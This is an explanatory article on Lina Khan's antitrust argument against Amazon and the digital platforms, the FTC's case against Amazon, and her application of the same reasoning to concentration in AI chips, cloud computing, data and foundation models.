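# Lina Khan's neo-Brandeisian antitrust framework and AI market concentration

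## What did Khan argue about Amazon and the digital platforms?

Lina Khan is an American legal scholar, born in London in 1989. She chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law, from June 2021 to January 2025. She teaches at Columbia Law School and has headed Columbia University's new Center for Law and the Economy since April 2026. In July 2026 she also became chair of the New York City Economic Development Corporation under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. She is the best-known member of the neo-Brandeisian school, which treats concentrated private power as a harm in itself, and she has recently applied its reasoning to the companies that supply the chips, computing, data and models for AI.

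Khan first developed that reasoning about Amazon in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2016), a student article that the Yale Law Journal published in January 2017. In it, she tries to explain how a firm with low prices and satisfied customers could still endanger competition. Antitrust lawyers at the time had few terms for this idea, and most of the article's first half explains why.

### The consumer welfare standard and its opponents

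American antitrust law rests on a few short statutes, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Acts of 1914. They forbid monopolization, restraints of trade and mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and they leave judges to decide what those words mean. Through the 1960s, judges focused on market structure, meaning who controls what in a market, how firms depend on one another, and how hard it is to enter. On this view, a few large firms can collude more easily than many small ones, and they can also keep newcomers out and get better terms from suppliers and workers.

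Lawyers and economists around the University of Chicago displaced that view in the 1970s and 1980s. Robert Bork, then a Yale law professor, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that antitrust's only legitimate goal was to maximize consumer welfare. Unusually, he counted a monopoly's owners as consumers too, so in his view a monopoly reduced consumer welfare only by holding goods back from the market, not by taking more money from buyers. Courts adopted the phrase without his definition. The Supreme Court used it in 1979, and judges and agencies came to apply it mainly by looking at prices and output for consumers, a practice now called the consumer welfare standard.

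The appeal of Bork's view is easiest to see in Utah Pie, a case he hated. In 1958 the Utah Pie company had 66.5 percent of frozen pie sales in Salt Lake City. National bakers cut their prices there below cost, and by 1961 Utah Pie's share had fallen to 45.3 percent. The Supreme Court ruled for Utah Pie in 1967, punishing the national bakers for making a nearly monopolized market more competitive. Khan grants that the result "seemed perverse".

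Bork's followers drew the lesson that predatory pricing, selling below cost to drive out or discipline rivals, hardly ever happens. The predator's losses are certain. Its reward depends on the rival leaving and on nobody else coming in once prices rise. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Matsushita* (1986) and turned it into a test in *Brooke Group* (1993). A plaintiff must now show that recoupment is likely: that later high prices will earn back the losses, with interest. If L is the loss, r the interest rate and G the extra profit in each later year from prices above the competitive level, the plaintiff has to make it plausible that

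G₁/(1+r) + G₂/(1+r)² + … ≥ L.

Plaintiffs have seldom managed it. Khan could name only one recent case that had even survived a motion for summary judgment.

The Chicago School was equally relaxed about vertical integration, where one firm operates at several stages of a supply chain. Earlier courts had feared foreclosure, the use of an input or a sales channel to shut out rivals who need it. For example, a flour mill that buys a bakery may overcharge other bakers or refuse to serve them. Chicago scholars replied that the mill gains nothing by doing so. Suppose a loaf sells for at most $5 and baking it costs $2. A mill with a monopoly on flour can already charge $3 for the flour in each loaf, and it still gets $3 a loaf if it buys every bakery in town. The arithmetic holds if each loaf needs a fixed amount of flour. The argument also depends on the mill's monopoly being secure, whereas the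 older worry was partly that a newcomer would now have to build both a mill and a bakery to compete.

Khan instead argues for an older idea of what antitrust is for. Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939, defended what he called industrial liberty, people's freedom from private rulers in their trades. Senator John Sherman had made a similar argument in 1890, saying that Americans should not endure "a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of life's necessities. Khan reads the debates in Congress as evidence that legislators wanted to disperse power, keep markets open to small firms and protect suppliers as well as buyers. Prices were steady or falling when the Sherman Act passed, so high prices alone cannot explain the anger behind it.

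Khan also addresses people who care only about consumers. She argues that consumers want quality, variety and new products as well as low prices, and that a test that waits for prices to rise catches a monopoly only after it has formed. She would instead protect the competitive process and look at market structure for signs that a firm can distort it. She says she is not calling for a strict return to the economics of the 1950s, which held that structure largely determined conduct. She would examine entry barriers, conflicts of interest, gatekeepers, control over data, and bargaining power. She does not say how much weight each factor should get, a point her critics have stressed.

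### Losses that investors were glad to pay for

Khan organizes her study of Amazon around three questions: whether the company's structure creates conflicts of interest, whether it can carry an advantage from one line of business into another, and whether the market encourages and permits predatory pricing.

Khan begins with Amazon's pricing. In 2015 Amazon took in $107 billion, yet its highest annual profit to that point was less than 1 percent of sales. Its shares traded at more than 900 times earnings. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, had said in his first letter to shareholders that he would put growth ahead of profit, and the share price rose several times when the company reported a loss. Khan argues that the predator Bork described has to fund its own price war and fears the losses, while Amazon's investors rewarded it directly for gaining market share. Predatory pricing is therefore rational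 for such a firm, although judges presume that it is irrational.

Amazon Prime, the membership that bundles free delivery with other services, is a small example of this pattern. By one 2011 estimate, Amazon lost at least $11 a year on each member, who paid $79 and cost the company at least $90. Members spent about $1,500 a year on the site, compared with $625 for other customers, though part of that gap must be because heavy shoppers were the most likely to join. When Amazon raised the fee to $99 in 2014, 95 percent of members in a survey said they would definitely or probably renew.

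Khan's fullest example is Amazon's purchase of Quidsi, which ran Diapers.com and had grown within a few years to $300 million in annual sales. In 2009 Quidsi's founders turned down an offer from Amazon. Soon afterwards Amazon cut its prices for diapers and other baby goods by up to 30 percent. When Quidsi's managers changed their prices, they saw Amazon's software change Amazon's prices in response at once. In September 2010 Amazon launched Amazon Mom, which gave parents a free year of Prime and a further 30 percent off diapers ordered monthly. Quidsi's managers calculated that Amazon would lose $100 million on diapers in three months.

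Quidsi's growth slowed, and its investors became reluctant to invest more. Walmart bid for the company, while Amazon offered $540 million and threatened to keep cutting prices. The founders accepted Amazon's offer although Walmart's final bid was higher. The journalist whose account Khan follows says they did so out of fear. The FTC reviewed the deal for four and a half months and allowed it. Amazon then closed its program for parents to new members for a time in November 2011. By February 2012 it had cut the program's 30 percent discount to 20 percent and the free year of Prime to three months. In 2014 it reduced the discount on baby wipes from 20 percent to 5 percent.

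Bork thought such a campaign was hopeless. He wrote that a shoe shop is easy to drive out but also easy to replace, while a railroad is hard to replace but also hard to drive out, because its tracks have no other use. Khan answers that an online shop is both easy to drive out and hard to replace. A rival can easily absorb the loser's brand and customers, and a newcomer needs an expensive brand or platform to attract any traffic.

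To recover $100 million over five years at 10 percent interest, Amazon would have needed about $26 million a year in extra profit, equal to roughly 9 percent of Quidsi's annual sales. That is conceivable. But the legal test in *Brooke Group* counts only profit from prices above the competitive level. Khan documents that prices rose from a level below cost, and they may not have exceeded the competitive level. Amazon shut Quidsi down in the spring of 2017 and said that the business had not been profitable. This is hard to reconcile with successful recoupment, though it is consistent with the removal of a rival.

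### Rivals who are also customers

Khan also argues that some firms must buy from Amazon to compete with it. This gives Amazon a conflict of interest and lets it use its advantage in one line of business to gain an advantage in another. She illustrates both problems with a chain of events in parcel delivery.

Amazon shipped so much that it could demand low rates from carriers such as UPS, which earned $1 billion from it in 2015. Khan cites some estimates that the discount was 70 percent, though the newspaper report behind that figure gives it for big retailers generally. The carriers made up the difference by charging small merchants more. Amazon then offered those merchants its own warehousing and delivery service, Fulfillment by Amazon, which was cheaper than dealing with the carriers directly, partly because Amazon's bargaining had raised the rates small merchants paid. Merchants who signed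 up also tended to rank higher in Amazon's search results. None of this raised prices for Amazon's shoppers, so an enforcer who looked only at those prices would have found nothing wrong.

Khan also argued that Amazon could use outside merchants' sales data to compete with them. More than two million of these merchants sold through Amazon's site in 2015 and paid between 6 and 50 percent of their sales in fees, and Amazon could see what each of them sold. One merchant was selling up to a hundred stuffed-animal pillows a day until, just before the holidays, Amazon listed the same product at the same price and gave its own offer the better position. The merchant's sales fell to twenty a day. The example comes from a newspaper's account of one seller, and Khan concedes that public information about the practice was limited. Her article establishes Amazon's incentive to do this much better than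 it establishes how often Amazon did it.

Khan proposes two remedies, and which one applies depends on whether the market can still support several competitors. If it can, she thinks the law should restore competition. She would have courts presume predation when a dominant platform sells below cost, and she would either subject vertical mergers to much stricter review or bar dominant platforms from integrating at all. Such a bar is called structural separation, and it keeps a dominant platform from competing with the businesses that depend on it. Her 2019 Columbia Law Review article, *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, examines it at length. If the economics of the business favor a single dominant firm, she would have the law allow that firm and regulate it through common carriage, the duty to serve all customers on equal terms that legislatures long ago imposed on railroads and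 telephone networks.

Separation removes a platform's motive to favor its own goods, but it also eliminates any savings and extra competition those goods had brought. Common carriage keeps the savings, but a regulator must then detect unequal treatment inside a ranking algorithm, year after year.

### The House investigation

In 2019 Khan joined the staff of the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, which was investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The inquiry ran for more than sixteen months and included seven hearings, nearly 1.3 million internal documents and interviews with more than 240 market participants (Mann, 2020, *US Congress calls out Big Tech market power*). It ended in October 2020 with *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (House Judiciary Committee, 2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff. The committee's staff list has Khan as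 counsel alongside several others, under chief counsel Slade Bond, so readers cannot assume that every line is hers.

The staff report still clearly resembles her article. The staff found that each of the four companies was a gatekeeper over a channel that other businesses needed to reach customers: search for Google, the app store for Apple, social networking for Facebook and online retail for Amazon. Each used that position to charge fees and dictate terms, to watch potential rivals and then copy them, buy them or cut them off, and to favor its own services. EPIC's *House Judiciary Committee Reports on Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) reproduces a passage that blames platform dominance for having "diminished consumer choice, eroded innovation and entrepreneurship", weakened the press and undermined privacy, but does not mention prices.

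The staff criticized the enforcers nearly as harshly. They counted more than 560 acquisitions by the four companies since 1988, few of which the agencies had investigated, according to Clifford Chance's *US House Report on Competition in Digital Markets Focuses on Big Tech* (2020). They also noted that in a hundred years the FTC had issued only one rule defining an unfair method of competition.

Their recommendations to Congress went further than what most antitrust reformers had asked for. They wanted structural separation for dominant platforms, a duty not to discriminate, and rules that would let users move their data and let competing services connect. They also wanted any acquisition by a dominant platform to be presumed unlawful unless the company could justify it. They asked Congress to overrule *Brooke Group* so that a plaintiff could prove predatory pricing without proving recoupment.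 The full House Judiciary Committee adopted the report in April 2021 and approved bills on separation and discrimination two months later. The full House did not vote on either bill before that Congress ended.

### Two objections

Herbert Hovenkamp, who co-wrote the leading American antitrust treatise, called Khan's claims "technically undisciplined, untestable, and even incoherent". He complains that she never explains how a retailer that does not make its goods could recover its losses by raising prices later, when any other shop could buy the same diapers and undercut it. Because she also denies that predation requires a later price rise, he concludes that she has confused predation with investment.

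Khan's discussion of e-books is largely about recoupment, which means earning back the losses from below-cost pricing. In 2009 Amazon had around 90 percent of e-book sales, and it began selling bestsellers for $9.99 that had cost it as much as $14.99. Other shops could not simply undercut it later, because copy protection tied a customer's library to Amazon's Kindle reader. Khan names several ways Amazon could earn the money back. It could charge more for obscure titles or printed books, set personal prices that no outsider can track, or bill publishers for services that had been free, such as the pre-order button, for which it demanded payment from the publisher Hachette. Judges look for higher prices on the goods that were discounted, so they would miss most of these. Phillip Areeda and Hovenkamp's textbook, which Khan cites, says the courts "have not dealt adequately with this problem"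 of recoupment through other products.

Khan, though, offers only possibilities. She admits that the evidence on Amazon's book prices is fragmentary, and the Justice Department had found the e-book business as a whole consistently profitable from its launch. A stronger objection is that a company can report no profit for years because it is building warehouses and entering new trades, without selling anything below cost. Shareholders who pay 900 times earnings expect large profits one day, so their patience only postpones the question of where those profits will come from. The source might be monopoly prices, or it might be cloud computing and cheaper logistics. Khan's presumption against below-cost pricing by dominant platforms would at least force the company to explain which, but she has no test for distinguishing price cuts that win customers from those that trap them.

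Atkinson and Ward use the economics of two-sided markets to object to Khan's argument. A platform in such a market serves two groups that need each other, as a newspaper serves readers and advertisers. Charging one group less than cost is often profitable because that group's presence is valuable to the other. Newspapers have long sold copies this way without being accused of predation. A low price on one side of the market is therefore weak evidence of predation.

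Khan also relies on the economics of two-sided markets. She cites Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole's founding paper on the subject against the Justice Department, which in her view had analyzed e-books as if they were printed ones. Her best answer to the two-sidedness objection is that shoppers get cheap goods and delivery, while merchants and publishers who cannot reach those shoppers any other way pay rising fees. Settling the matter would require adding up the gains and losses on both sides, which neither her article nor a general appeal to two-sidedness does. The objection also does not apply to some of her evidence. In the diaper war, Amazon was an ordinary retailer that bought diapers and resold them at a loss, and no second group of customers was paying for the discount.

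### The case against Amazon

On September 26, 2023, the FTC, chaired by Khan, and a group of states sued Amazon in federal court in Seattle. Fortune (2024) reported that Judge John Chun let the agency's case go forward and dismissed a few of the states' claims. The trial, previously scheduled for October 2026, is now scheduled for March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). It may be delayed again, as the two sides have argued over whether a delay in a parallel California case must push it back, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

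The two sides spent much of 2026 disputing evidence. The FTC accused Amazon executives, including Bezos, of using self-deleting Signal messages to hide the purpose of the company's pricing rules, and Amazon denied hiding anything. In July, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, Chun ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had wrongly withheld as privileged. Rhodes (2026) writes in *Price Fixing* that both sides filed their last pretrial answers on November 25, with replies due on December 23. Chun will decide the case without a jury and has not yet ruled on whether Amazon broke the law.

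The complaint is more conventional than the article. It contains no claim of predatory pricing, and its central charge is that Amazon keeps prices up, a theory of harm that Bork's followers could accept if the facts support it. Most purchases on the site go through the Buy Box, the panel with the button that adds an item to the cart. The FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has removed a seller's offer from the Buy Box when its software finds the same item at a lower price elsewhere, and that until 2019 Amazon's contracts also forbade sellers from offering those lower prices. A merchant who pays Amazon's fees and would like to charge less on another site therefore raises the price there instead, and the fees end up in prices across the web. The agency and the states estimate that this costs American shoppers more than $11 billion a year.

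The second half of the 2017 article has held up better. The FTC alleges that Amazon makes sellers use its warehouses to qualify for Prime, which is close to Khan's complaint about Fulfillment by Amazon. It also alleges that Amazon biases search results and charges heavy fees to merchants who have no alternative. The agency has continued the case under the Republican leadership that replaced Khan. It has asked for an injunction against these practices, and in April 2026 the court ordered it to answer Amazon's request for a list of the remedies it plans to seek.

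## How does she apply the argument to chips, cloud, data and models?

Khan thinks many AI developers, like Amazon's merchants, depend on companies that also compete with them. She made the case in a New York Times essay in May 2023. Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, quotes her warning that "a handful of powerful businesses control the necessary raw materials" for AI. By raw materials she meant cloud services, computing power and large stores of data.

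She has since applied the argument to every layer of the AI stack: chips, cloud computing, data, foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses) and applications. In February 2024 she said the FTC was looking for chokepoints in each layer, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan*.

In a July 2026 interview with the economist Paul Krugman, *Lina Khan on AI and More* (2026), Khan explained why a chokepoint in one layer matters to the others. Some layers tip quickly toward a single firm, partly because of network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. If no rule obliges that firm to serve everyone on equal terms, it can favor its own business in the next layer, which may then become a monopoly too, even though its economics did not require one. Khan accepts that vertical integration can have benefits, but she objects when a firm that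 controls a bottleneck also competes in a layer that could support many firms. ML Strategies' *FTC Chair Khan* (2024) reports that in March 2024 she was still asking whether antitrust would be enough to prevent this or whether AI needed the kind of rules used for infrastructure.

### From chips to search results

**Chips.** Khan told Krugman that the FTC had heard concerns about how Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had become "a core gatekeeper". She did not say what Nvidia had done with that position. Her more concrete example is Nvidia's $40 billion bid for Arm, whose designs rival chipmakers use. Nvidia dropped the bid in 2022 after the FTC sued. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), a February speech to founders and investors, she said the merger would have given Nvidia control over technology its rivals relied on. She had found the same conflict of interest at Amazon. She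 added that both companies had prospered since. But Nvidia became the leading AI chipmaker without Arm, so stopping the merger did not prevent the dominance that now worries her.

FTC staff described another source of Nvidia's power in their study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, so developers who switch suppliers have to rewrite the software that controls the chips. This makes it harder for them to leave Nvidia, much as copy protection made it harder for readers to leave Kindle.

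**Cloud.** New AI companies usually rent computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent it out and also develop their own models. Khan wrote in her 2023 essay that dominant firms could use such inputs "to exclude or discriminate against downstream rivals". In 2026 she said the FTC had heard that cloud companies might be getting privileged access across the supply chain.

Khan's Amazon argument fits the cloud most closely, with rented computing in place of the storefront and developers in place of merchants. *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, a June 2023 post by FTC staff, describes how a cloud company could favor itself and its partners over newcomers, or lock developers in by charging them heavily to move their data elsewhere.

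**Data.** Khan's essay counted data among the inputs that a few firms control. FTC staff explained in their post that established companies have collected user data for years and have better tools for gathering more. Newcomers would find it hardest to catch up in fields such as health care and finance. The staff also noted that holding a lot of data is not unlawful.

Khan is also concerned about how companies obtain permission to use data. In her February 2024 speech, she said that a company wanting to train AI on data it already holds should tell its users rather than quietly rewrite its terms of service. Two years later she cited Google's email and document services as an example, though she did not identify a particular change in their terms. This complaint rests mainly on consumer protection law and would apply equally to a small company.

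Her competition argument about data is closer to the Amazon article. Start-ups told her they feared that using a large firm's model would give that firm competitively sensitive information. Amazon's merchants had the same worry about their sales figures. The FTC's 2025 study offers some support. Documents showed that at least one cloud company tracked how often customers chose its own models over outside ones and used the figures in business decisions. This is better evidence than Khan had about Amazon, but it does not show that the company copied anyone.

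**Foundation models.** Khan's remarks about tipping concern the layers of the stack in general, but FTC staff addressed models specifically in a 2023 post. They suggested that a model with more users could learn from them, improve and so attract still more users. They also thought the cost of training a model from scratch might leave the best ones in the hands of a few incumbents. They presented both as possibilities and said that cheaper or publicly available models could change these outcomes.

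The comparison with Amazon is weaker here because a merchant benefits directly from having more shoppers on a site, while a chatbot's user benefits from other users only if the company can use their conversations to improve its model. The staff gave no measure of the size of that effect.

Google Search now often answers questions with AI summaries of what other websites have published. Khan told Krugman that Google had once been "a turnstile to the rest of the web" and that the summaries now keep people on Google. Publishers lose the visits that pay for their reporting, while Google uses that reporting in its answers. She called the fall in publishers' traffic "staggering" but gave no figure.

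The House investigators had already criticized Google for favoring its own services in search results, and Khan regards the summaries as a more severe version of that practice. As with Amazon's parcel charges, the immediate harm falls on suppliers and does not show up in consumer prices, though readers may later lose news that publishers can no longer afford to produce. Khan also argues that Google uses Chrome and Search to give its AI services an advantage over rivals. But people may simply prefer those services, and a rise in Google's share would not show which explanation is correct.

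### When it pays to weaken a customer

All of these claims assume that a supplier would gain by harming its own customers. Suppose a start-up pays a cloud company $10 million a year for computing, and $3 million of that is the cloud company's profit. The cloud company also sells a model that competes with the start-up's. It keeps the rental price the same but gives the start-up slower service and makes it wait longer for new chips.

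The start-up's product gets worse and a third of its customers leave. It then rents a third less computing, which costs the cloud company $1 million in profit. If the departing customers all switch to the cloud company's model and bring in $2 million in profit, the cloud company gains $1 million overall. If only half of them switch, it breaks even. If the start-up moves to another cloud, the company loses all $3 million in profit it made from the start-up and may win no customers. A shortage of computing makes the tactic cheaper, because the cloud company can rent the unused machines to someone else.

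Chicago scholars would ask why the cloud company does not simply charge the start-up more, as the flour mill could charge more for flour. One answer is that a company with a single price list cannot easily raise the price for one rival, but it can give that rival worse service. This answer is weaker for large developers, who negotiate their own prices.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out the general condition. His supplier sells other developers access to its model and also runs an application of its own, so the cloud example extends his analysis by one layer. The supplier does best by giving its own application better service than its rivals get when

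α · m · s₀ · [(1 − s₀) + s] > p · ρ · η / q.

The left side is what the supplier gains from customers who switch to its application. α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model's service, m is the supplier's profit margin on its application, s₀ is that application's market share, and s is each rival's market share. The right side is the revenue the supplier loses when rivals leave. It depends on the price of access p, the probability ρ that a rival enters the market, the quality of service q that rivals receive, and η, which measures how readily rivals leave when that quality falls.

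Foreclosure is therefore profitable when the supplier's own application makes money and rivals cannot easily switch to another model. It is unprofitable when the supplier earns most of its money by selling access, or when developers can switch easily. Besanson gives Anthropic as an example of both situations. About 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses and developers, so it has little reason to degrade their service to help its consumer chatbot. The incentive is stronger in coding, where Anthropic's Claude Code competes with tools built on the same Claude models. As of April 2026, he had found no public evidence that Anthropic had favored its own product.

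In a two-period version of the model, the supplier treats everyone equally until developers have built their products around its service. It can then worsen the service until leaving becomes as attractive as staying. If switching would cost a start-up $2 million, the supplier can impose almost that much harm before the start-up leaves.

Besanson assumes a single supplier, and competition among several would weaken the incentive. He also estimates the gap in service quality for four companies and puts Google's highest, at about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. His formula cannot produce that figure from his own inputs. The gap equals the left side of the condition minus the right, divided by a cost parameter that he sets to 1. With his inputs for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and 20 equal rivals), the left side cannot exceed about 0.08, whatever the market shares are. The condition is a useful guide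 to when foreclosure is profitable, but his ranking of the companies needs other support.

### Would a cloud company want efficient models?

Khan sees another conflict of interest in the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn more when AI models use more computing, and they also influence how developers build those models. She told Krugman there was "a question to be asked" about whether such firms have the right incentives to make models efficient. She noticed the problem after the Chinese developer DeepSeek succeeded with a cheaper model. When Krugman suggested that these companies have no incentive to help models use less computing, she said she thought that was right.

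The stronger version is hard to defend. A cloud company's computing sales depend on how much computing each task uses and how many tasks customers run. If a model needs half as much computing per task and its lower price more than doubles the number of tasks, total use goes up. A more efficient model also lowers the cost of running the cloud company's own AI products and, when chips are scarce, frees capacity that the company can sell.

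Documents in the 2025 FTC study also provide some evidence against Khan's concern. One described an interest in having senior employees work with a partner to make its models respond faster, and a participant in another chip-design collaboration estimated that the collaboration had improved performance for the price. Khan's concern is more plausible where demand would grow little as prices fell, or where a cloud company kept efficiency gains for its own products. She gives no example of either in her interview.

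### What the FTC found in three partnerships

The FTC under Khan studied three of these relationships. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over contracts, internal analyses and other documents. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand such information for a study even when it is not preparing a case. The companies supplied material through September 2024, and staff published their findings in January 2025 with confidential details removed.

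The sums in the study come from company statements and press reports:

| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

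Much of the money therefore returned to the investors as cloud revenue, which FTC staff called "circular spending". Anthropic reportedly committed more money to Google than Google invested in it. One cloud company wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself, which limited the risk of the deal.

The investors' control varied. Amazon and Google reportedly held shares in Anthropic without voting rights. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024 and was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one investor received advance notice of important decisions, and at least one contract effectively kept the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

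Cloud companies also gained access to some of their partners' technology and finances. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and another planned to train its own models on its partner's output. In return, the partners received scarce computing power, sometimes at much larger discounts than some of those advertised, and could reach the cloud companies' business customers.

Staff named three risks: other developers might lose access to computing and skilled workers, partners might find it hard to switch clouds, and cloud companies might use confidential information to compete with their partners. The evidence on switching is fairly concrete. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

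The evidence on start-ups is harder to interpret. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. Chips were scarce then, so the company might have turned them away even without a partner to favor. FTC staff did not know whether the problem had continued. They made no finding of illegal conduct and said they had not analyzed how the partnerships affected competition. Khan said in the FTC press release that such partnerships can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", which goes somewhat further than her staff's evidence.

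The two Republican commissioners supported publishing the study but dissented from its section on risks. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the section speculation and told readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He still wanted the FTC to make sure large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt competition. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objections but thought the study left no doubt that the three cloud companies were shaping how AI develops.

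The partnerships have since become less exclusive. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that it would give up exclusivity over OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for the right to match other offers, and it gave up that right in October. It also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and by March 2026 it had added Anthropic's Claude models to its Copilot office assistant, according to Besanson. He thinks competition and regulatory scrutiny pushed Microsoft to offer more than one developer's models. A developer that uses several clouds is harder to lock in, but all three cloud companies are now investors in Anthropic, so developers' wider choice of clouds has also extended those companies' financial reach.

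### Open models and the missing price war

Khan sees open-weight models as one way to loosen these ties. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so others can run and adapt the models. She told Krugman that such models can be "an input into more competition" and that open source can be very profitable. A start-up that adapts an open-weight model avoids the cost of training one from scratch and can choose who hosts it. The start-up still needs chips and computing power, so open models do not remove bottlenecks in the supply of either.

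FTC staff wrote in their 2023 post that open image generators soon surpassed the proprietary models that had inspired them, and that people could adapt them on inexpensive hardware. Some users also removed the built-in restrictions and made intimate images of people without their consent. The staff warned that a company might use openness to attract developers and then close its system, the pattern in Besanson's two-period model. Control over the distribution of open models could become another chokepoint. The Justice Department is reportedly investigating Nvidia's $13 billion acquisition of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*.

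Predatory pricing is prominent in Khan's Amazon article but almost absent from her argument about AI. She did not raise it in her February 2024 speech or her interview with Krugman. The FTC staff's 2023 list of possible abuses includes tying products together, exclusive deals, discrimination and buying up rivals, but not selling below cost. Besanson's supplier can shut out rivals without predatory pricing. The closest parallel is the discounted computing that cloud companies gave their partners, but the FTC study did not establish that any cloud company sold it below cost.

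OpenAI and Anthropic also had more bargaining power with the cloud companies than a merchant selling stuffed-animal pillows had with Amazon, which could replace anything the merchant offered. The cloud companies wanted the two developers' models badly enough to invest billions of dollars, and one wrote that it risked falling behind if it waited for its own models to mature.

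## Why does she want government to act early, and how?

The bargaining power that OpenAI and Anthropic had with the cloud companies may not last. Khan's case for early action assumes that a new technology gives newcomers such a position only for a short time. In February 2024, as Axios reported, she said she wanted to tackle monopoly "before it becomes fully fledged". Her argument runs as follows:

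1. A new technology briefly opens a market, because customers have not yet settled on a supplier.
2. Established companies use that time to secure control of what newcomers need.
3. Once the market has tipped toward one firm, remedies come late and restore little competition.
4. Enforcers should therefore act while the market is forming.

The conclusion also depends on Khan's unstated assumption that enforcers can tell, while a market is young, which conduct will close it to competitors. Her critics mostly attack that assumption.

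### What happened when government waited, and when it sued

Khan cites the internet of the 2000s as an example of government waiting too long. In her May 2023 essay, as Bove recounts, she called the growth of technology companies in those years "a cautionary tale" for AI. They offered services for free, later made money from them through "extensive surveillance", and came to dominate their markets. Frazier and Skrmetti, who is Tennessee's attorney general, draw a similar lesson from social media, where a few giants bought young competitors and regulators did not intervene.

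She contrasts this with cases in which the government did act. In 1956 the Justice Department settled a suit against AT&T, letting the company keep its equipment business but making it license its existing patents for free. Khan said in her February 2024 speech that young and small companies then built on the work of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. A second suit, filed in 1974, ended in a 1982 settlement that forced AT&T to give up its local telephone companies. Bove cites a study that credits the breakup with a 19 percent rise in telecommunications patents between 1981 and 1990, after a decade of flat or falling patenting.

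IBM had about 70 percent of the computer market when the government sued it in 1969. That year IBM began selling software separately from its machines, which helped an independent software industry grow. Khan credits the change with "trillions of dollars of growth". She also argues that the 1998 suit against Microsoft stopped the company from stifling web browsers and so left room for Google.

The government sued AT&T, IBM and Microsoft long after they had become dominant. These cases offer evidence that a suit can stop an established monopolist from taking over the next market, but none shows an enforcer spotting a monopoly before it formed. They therefore support action against Google, Microsoft and Amazon more than action against OpenAI or Anthropic, which had no older monopoly to extend.

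It is also hard to say how much the suits achieved. The government dropped the IBM case after 13 years without winning a judgment, and it failed to break up Microsoft. Khan says that even lost cases deter abuses, but when Axios asked her to support this, she cited only the Microsoft case.

### The argument from national champions

Some investors and executives want the government to protect the largest American AI companies because they compete with China. Khan thinks treating companies as national champions in this way is "quite dangerous". Her example is Boeing, which the government allowed in 1997 to buy McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large airliners. She wrote in a February 2025 New York Times essay that the merger "played a significant role in damaging Boeing's culture" and left the company with safety problems, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'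 *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025).

She told Krugman, more cautiously, that the lack of competition "probably played a role" alongside a move away from an engineering culture. Boeing still had to compete with Airbus for airlines' orders, so the loss of a domestic rival cannot be the whole explanation.

Her more direct evidence is DeepSeek, a Chinese newcomer that cheaply challenged the American companies. They had more money and computing power, and Washington had banned sales of the most advanced chips to China. Khan told Krugman that monopolies are good at improving existing products, but breakthroughs have usually come from outsiders.

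City Journal, in a critical account of her time at the FTC, uses the DeepSeek example to argue that if a newcomer can disrupt the giants cheaply, there is less need for an activist agency. But Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, points out that DeepSeek drew partly on open models from Meta and Alibaba. Newcomers may therefore depend on large companies' willingness to publish their work.

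### Two cases against Meta

In July 2022 Khan's FTC sued to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app called Supernatural. Meta had no such app, but the agency argued that it would otherwise have built one, so the purchase would remove a future competitor from a very young market.

Judge Edward Davila refused to block the deal in early 2023. He accepted that a merger can be illegal because it removes a company that has not yet entered the market, and he agreed with the FTC that dedicated virtual-reality fitness apps were a separate market. But the agency had to show a "reasonable probability" that Meta would have entered without buying Within, which he took to mean a chance noticeably above 50 percent. Meta had the money and the engineers, but the FTC did not show that Meta could produce workout content itself or that it had a firm plan to turn its game Beat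 Saber into a fitness app. The agency also did not prove that existing app makers were already competing harder because they feared Meta's arrival.

The other case, against Meta, came years after the deals it challenged. The FTC sued in December 2020, before Khan joined, over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which the agency had allowed at the time. A judge found that the first complaint lacked enough detail, and Khan's FTC filed a more detailed one in August 2021. After a trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025.

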